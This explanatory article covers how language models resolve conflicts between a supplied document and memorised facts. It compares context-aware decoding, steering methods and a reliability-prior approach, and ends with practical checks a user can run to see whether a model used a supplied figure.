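Some methods make a model follow its documents more closely without retraining it. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, introduced context-aware decoding, which works as follows:

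1. The model calculates the probability of every possible next token with the document in the prompt.
2. It does the same without the document.
3. The method favours the tokens that the document made more likely, choosing each in proportion to p(with)<sup>1+α</sup> / p(without)<sup>α</sup>, where α sets the strength.

In their example, a document lists Argentina's World Cup wins as 1978, 1986 and 2022, but an older model asked for the total still answers "Two". Suppose the model gives "Two" a probability of 0.5 with the document and 0.8 without it, and gives "Three" 0.4 with the document and 0.1 without it. With α = 1, "Two" scores 0.5² / 0.8 ≈ 0.31 and "Three" scores 0.4² / 0.1 = 1.6. If only these two answers are counted, "Three" now has a probability of about 84%.

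On the altered passages that Longpre and colleagues created, this raised the rate at which Meta's LLaMA-30B gave the supplied answer from 9.6% to 37.7%. FLAN-T5 11B, a Google model trained to follow instructions, already gave the supplied answer 73.0% of the time. It gained only 4 points on the altered passages, but lost 3 points on the unaltered ones.

The calculation doesn't depend on which source is right. If the document had wrongly given three wins and the model had correctly remembered two, "Three" would still end up at 84%. Jiang, Wu and colleagues measured this in *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware* (2026), after finding out which facts each model knew. The table shows the percentage of answers from Meta's Llama3-8B that were exactly correct.

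| Method | Only document right | Only memory right | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answers | 59.5 | 4.5 | 64.8 |
| Context-aware decoding | 21.8 | 0.8 | 21.3 |
| Adaptive method | 75.0 | 33.3 | 76.8 |

Context-aware decoding almost eliminated correct answers when the document was wrong. It also did badly when the document was right, because it made answers too long or too short. Llama3-8B often copied a whole sentence, which exact-match scoring counts as an error, while Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B cut answers short, turning "Greenland shark" into "Greenland". On questions that require calculations from a table of figures, the method lowered accuracy in all four models in the main comparison. Llama3-8B's accuracy fell from 29.5% to 12.6%.

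The adaptive method, by Jiang and colleagues, checks at every token whether the model is more certain with the document or without it. If the document makes the model more certain, the method amplifies the document's influence. Otherwise, it shifts the answer back towards the model's memory. This helped Llama3-8B in all three situations. Qwen2.5-7B improved from 1% to 16% when only its memory was right, but lost 4 points when only the document was right. Both models still accepted most false documents, since a fluent falsehood can make a model very certain.

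Lee and colleagues report a much smaller drop in score on ordinary passages with context-aware decoding. Across six models with up to 14 billion parameters, it lowered the average score by 2.1 points on these passages and raised it by 7.8 on passages that contradicted memorised facts. All six models had post-training, unlike those in the table, and most of the scores gave partial credit to answers with extra or missing words.

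They also measured how much each part of the prompt matters. Replacing the passage with an unrelated one affected the model's answer about 22 times as much as reversing the instruction to use the passage. But the instruction had most of its effect when the passage contradicted the model's memory. Their method therefore amplifies the instruction and the passage separately, and amplifies the instruction twice as strongly. The method gained 7.2 points on contradictory passages and 0.8 on ordinary ones. The supplied answer always counts as correct in these tests, so the results can't show how the method would handle a misprint.

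### Steering towards the prompt or towards memory

Amplification can only push a model towards its documents. Steering can push it either way. Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*, steer by changing the model's internal state:

1. They give the model many questions on their own, such as "What is the capital of France?", and then the same questions after a false statement that names Lyon.
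2. They average the internal states for each group at the last token of the prompt, and find the layer where the two averages differ most in direction.
3. They subtract one average from the other. The result is a direction that points from the prompt towards memory.
4. For a new question, they add a multiple of that direction to the internal state. A positive multiple favours memory and a negative one favours the prompt.

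The table shows the effect on altered passages, in percentages of all answers.

| Model | Memorised answers, before → after steering towards memory | Supplied answers, before → after steering towards the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.7 → 56.8 | 49.4 → 55.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 46.5 → 54.6 | 36.7 → 56.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 32.8 → 80.9 | 52.6 → 65.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 42.2 → 59.0 | 45.8 → 60.2 |

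The gains vary widely between models, and over a third of answers still didn't match the passage after steering towards the prompt. The paper's table marks Llama's 55.5% as the best result of any method, but lists two other methods at 56.8% and 57.2%. Supplying more evidence had a larger effect. When Lou and colleagues provided eight times as much supporting context, Llama gave the supplied answer 73.5% of the time without steering.

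Also, only one of the two groups of prompts contains a passage, so the direction might partly reflect that difference. *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It* (2024) uses a tighter comparison that keeps the passage and question the same and changes only the instruction about which source to follow.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Continuously Steering LLMs Sensitivity to Contextual Knowledge with Proxy Models*, train one small model to follow the prompt and another to follow its memory. At each token, they subtract the second model's scores from the first's, multiply the difference by a chosen strength and add the result to the large model's scores. They don't modify the large model's internal state.

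Steering raised Qwen2.5-72B's score for following the prompt from 42.6 to 89.3, and Llama-3-70B's from 38.1 to 66.7, on a test that gives more weight to harder conflicts. Context-aware decoding raised Qwen's score to 67.7 but lowered Llama's slightly, to 37.0. The questions had only two options, the supplied answer and the memorised one, so the scores may overstate the effect on free-form answers. At the highest steering strength tested, Qwen's accuracy on a general knowledge test fell from 86.5% to 83.1%.

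A strength that suits accurate documents will be wrong for inaccurate ones. Someone has to choose the strength, and neither method includes a way to do so.

### Stating how likely the document is to be right

*Don't Pick a Winner*, from October 2026, makes that choice explicit. Its theoretical argument generalises the break-even sum. The score of any fixed rule, such as always following the document, changes linearly with the share of correct documents. The best strategy switches between rules as that share changes, so it never scores below any fixed rule and scores above most of them.

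The size of the disagreement between a document and a model's memory doesn't show which of them is wrong. *AdaCAD* (2024), a version of context-aware decoding, amplifies the document's effect more strongly the more the document changes the model's predictions. It avoids the roughly 24% loss that fixed amplification caused when document and memory agreed. But in *Don't Pick a Winner*'s tests with false documents, AdaCAD's average strength was nearly the same whether the model could answer correctly without the document (0.375) or not (0.367). On questions the model could answer correctly alone, a false document led to a wrong answer 20% of the time with an ordinary prompt and 70% with AdaCAD. With correct documents, AdaCAD had the best score of any method.

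The proposed system needs a number from the user, π, which is the probability that an answer found in the documents is right. It then works in four steps:

1. The model writes down what it knows about the question in six separate runs. Facts that recur in many runs count as more reliable.
2. A small trained network assigns a confidence to each fact.
3. The model reads the document together with these notes, and states both what the document gives and what it knows itself.
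4. A second trained component estimates the probability that each candidate answer is right, adjusts the document's candidates for π, and answers only if the best one exceeds 50%.

The adjustment in the last step is

logit P′ = logit P + logit π − logit 0.25,

where logit P is the logarithm of the odds P / (1 − P), and 0.25 is the share of correct documents in the training data. Suppose the component gives the document's figure a 40% chance, or odds of 2 to 3. If the user sets π at 0.9, the formula multiplies those odds by 27 and the chance rises to 95%. If the user sets π at 0.1, it divides them by three and the chance falls to 18%.

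In the paper's own test, one document in four was fully correct. Using a Qwen3.5 model, the system scored 45.3 (right answers minus wrong ones per 100 questions), while the best of the other methods scored 29.4. This advantage shrank to zero as the share of correct documents approached 100%, because copying is then the best strategy.

The system did less well elsewhere. On *ClashEval*, where 89% of the documents were altered, the version using Llama-3.1-8B scored −29.1, so it gave more wrong answers than right ones. It beat most rival methods but scored lower than one that ignored the document and often declined to answer. The component that estimates probabilities gave values that were far too high there, averaging 49% for answers that were right 18% of the time. On questions about housing law, where the Qwen model was usually wrong on its own, the system scored 2.0, compared with 11.4 for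 an ordinary prompt.

The system also depends on the user knowing π. A company could estimate it by checking a sample of its documents by hand, but someone asking about a single web page can only guess.

### What a change of wording can do

Most users of commercial models can't alter a model's internal states or token probabilities, but they can change the prompt. In tests by Wang and colleagues, prompting alone raised Llama-3-70B's score for following the supplied facts from 38 to 53.

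More forceful wording can lower a model's score. Sun and colleagues compared a neutral instruction to answer only from the passage with one saying that the model "MUST strictly and exclusively" use it. Mistral-7B scored 57.5 with the neutral instruction and 53.9 with the forceful one when the passage plausibly contradicted its memory. Across all tasks, forceful instructions lowered OLMo2-7B's average from 44.5 to 30.8.

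Sun and colleagues found that repeating a passage that contradicted a model's memorised knowledge helped the model answer from the passage at least as much as adding a carefully written explanation did. Repetition also makes a model more likely to use a wrong figure, so it suits numbers the user wants the model to assume better than numbers from documents that may be unreliable.

A user can also tell the model to restate every number in the prompt before answering. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) tested this instruction on a related problem, the tendency of an estimate to drift towards a number mentioned earlier. The instruction reduced the drift slightly on all five test questions, though chance could still explain the result. Longer reasoning did not reduce the drift.

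Telling a model that a supplied number conflicts with its memory may make it less likely to use that number. Jeripity Venkata had models answer from memory, then showed them a false statement with the words "New source disagrees". The models adopted the statement less often than when they saw it alone, but the test doesn't separate the effect of the warning from that of having already answered. A similar drop with a correct document would mean more overrides, so a user who is sure of a figure may do better to state it without first asking the model for its own.

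None of these studies tested whether having the model do the calculation in code helps, but there is good reason to expect that it would. If a program first sets the number of seconds in a minute to 100, every later line that uses that variable will use 100, and the user can see the value. The model may still write 60 further down, or call a standard date library that assumes 60-second minutes, so the code needs a quick read.

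### Checks a user can run

The most useful check is to change the supplied value and see whether the answer changes by the right amount. Suppose a tax rate has risen from 20% to 22%, and a user asks for the total of an invoice for two $2,500 items. The user then asks again in a new conversation with the rate set to 30%.

| Total at 22% | Total at 30% | Change | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
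| $6,100 | $6,500 | $400 | The model used the supplied rate throughout |
| $6,000 | $6,000 | None | The model used the old 20% both times |
| $6,050 | $6,250 | $200 | The model used the supplied rate for only one item |

The size of the change matters as well as its direction. In the last row the total rises with the rate, which could reassure a user who only checked that the answer had changed. The same mistake is easy to miss in the first answer alone, because $6,050 is less than 1% off.

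The test value should be far enough from the original to rule out rounding, but still believable, since models are less likely to use a wildly different figure. Models can give different answers to the same prompt, so each version is worth running several times when the result matters.

If the answer doesn't change, the user can compare it with the closed-book answer. A match suggests that the model used a memorised number instead of the supplied one. Otherwise, the model may have failed to find the supplied number or may have used another figure from the document. Asking the model to list every value it used, with its source, can help to distinguish these cases, though the calculation may still use values that differ from the list.

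These checks show only whether the model uses the supplied number, so the user still has to check a document's figure against its source.
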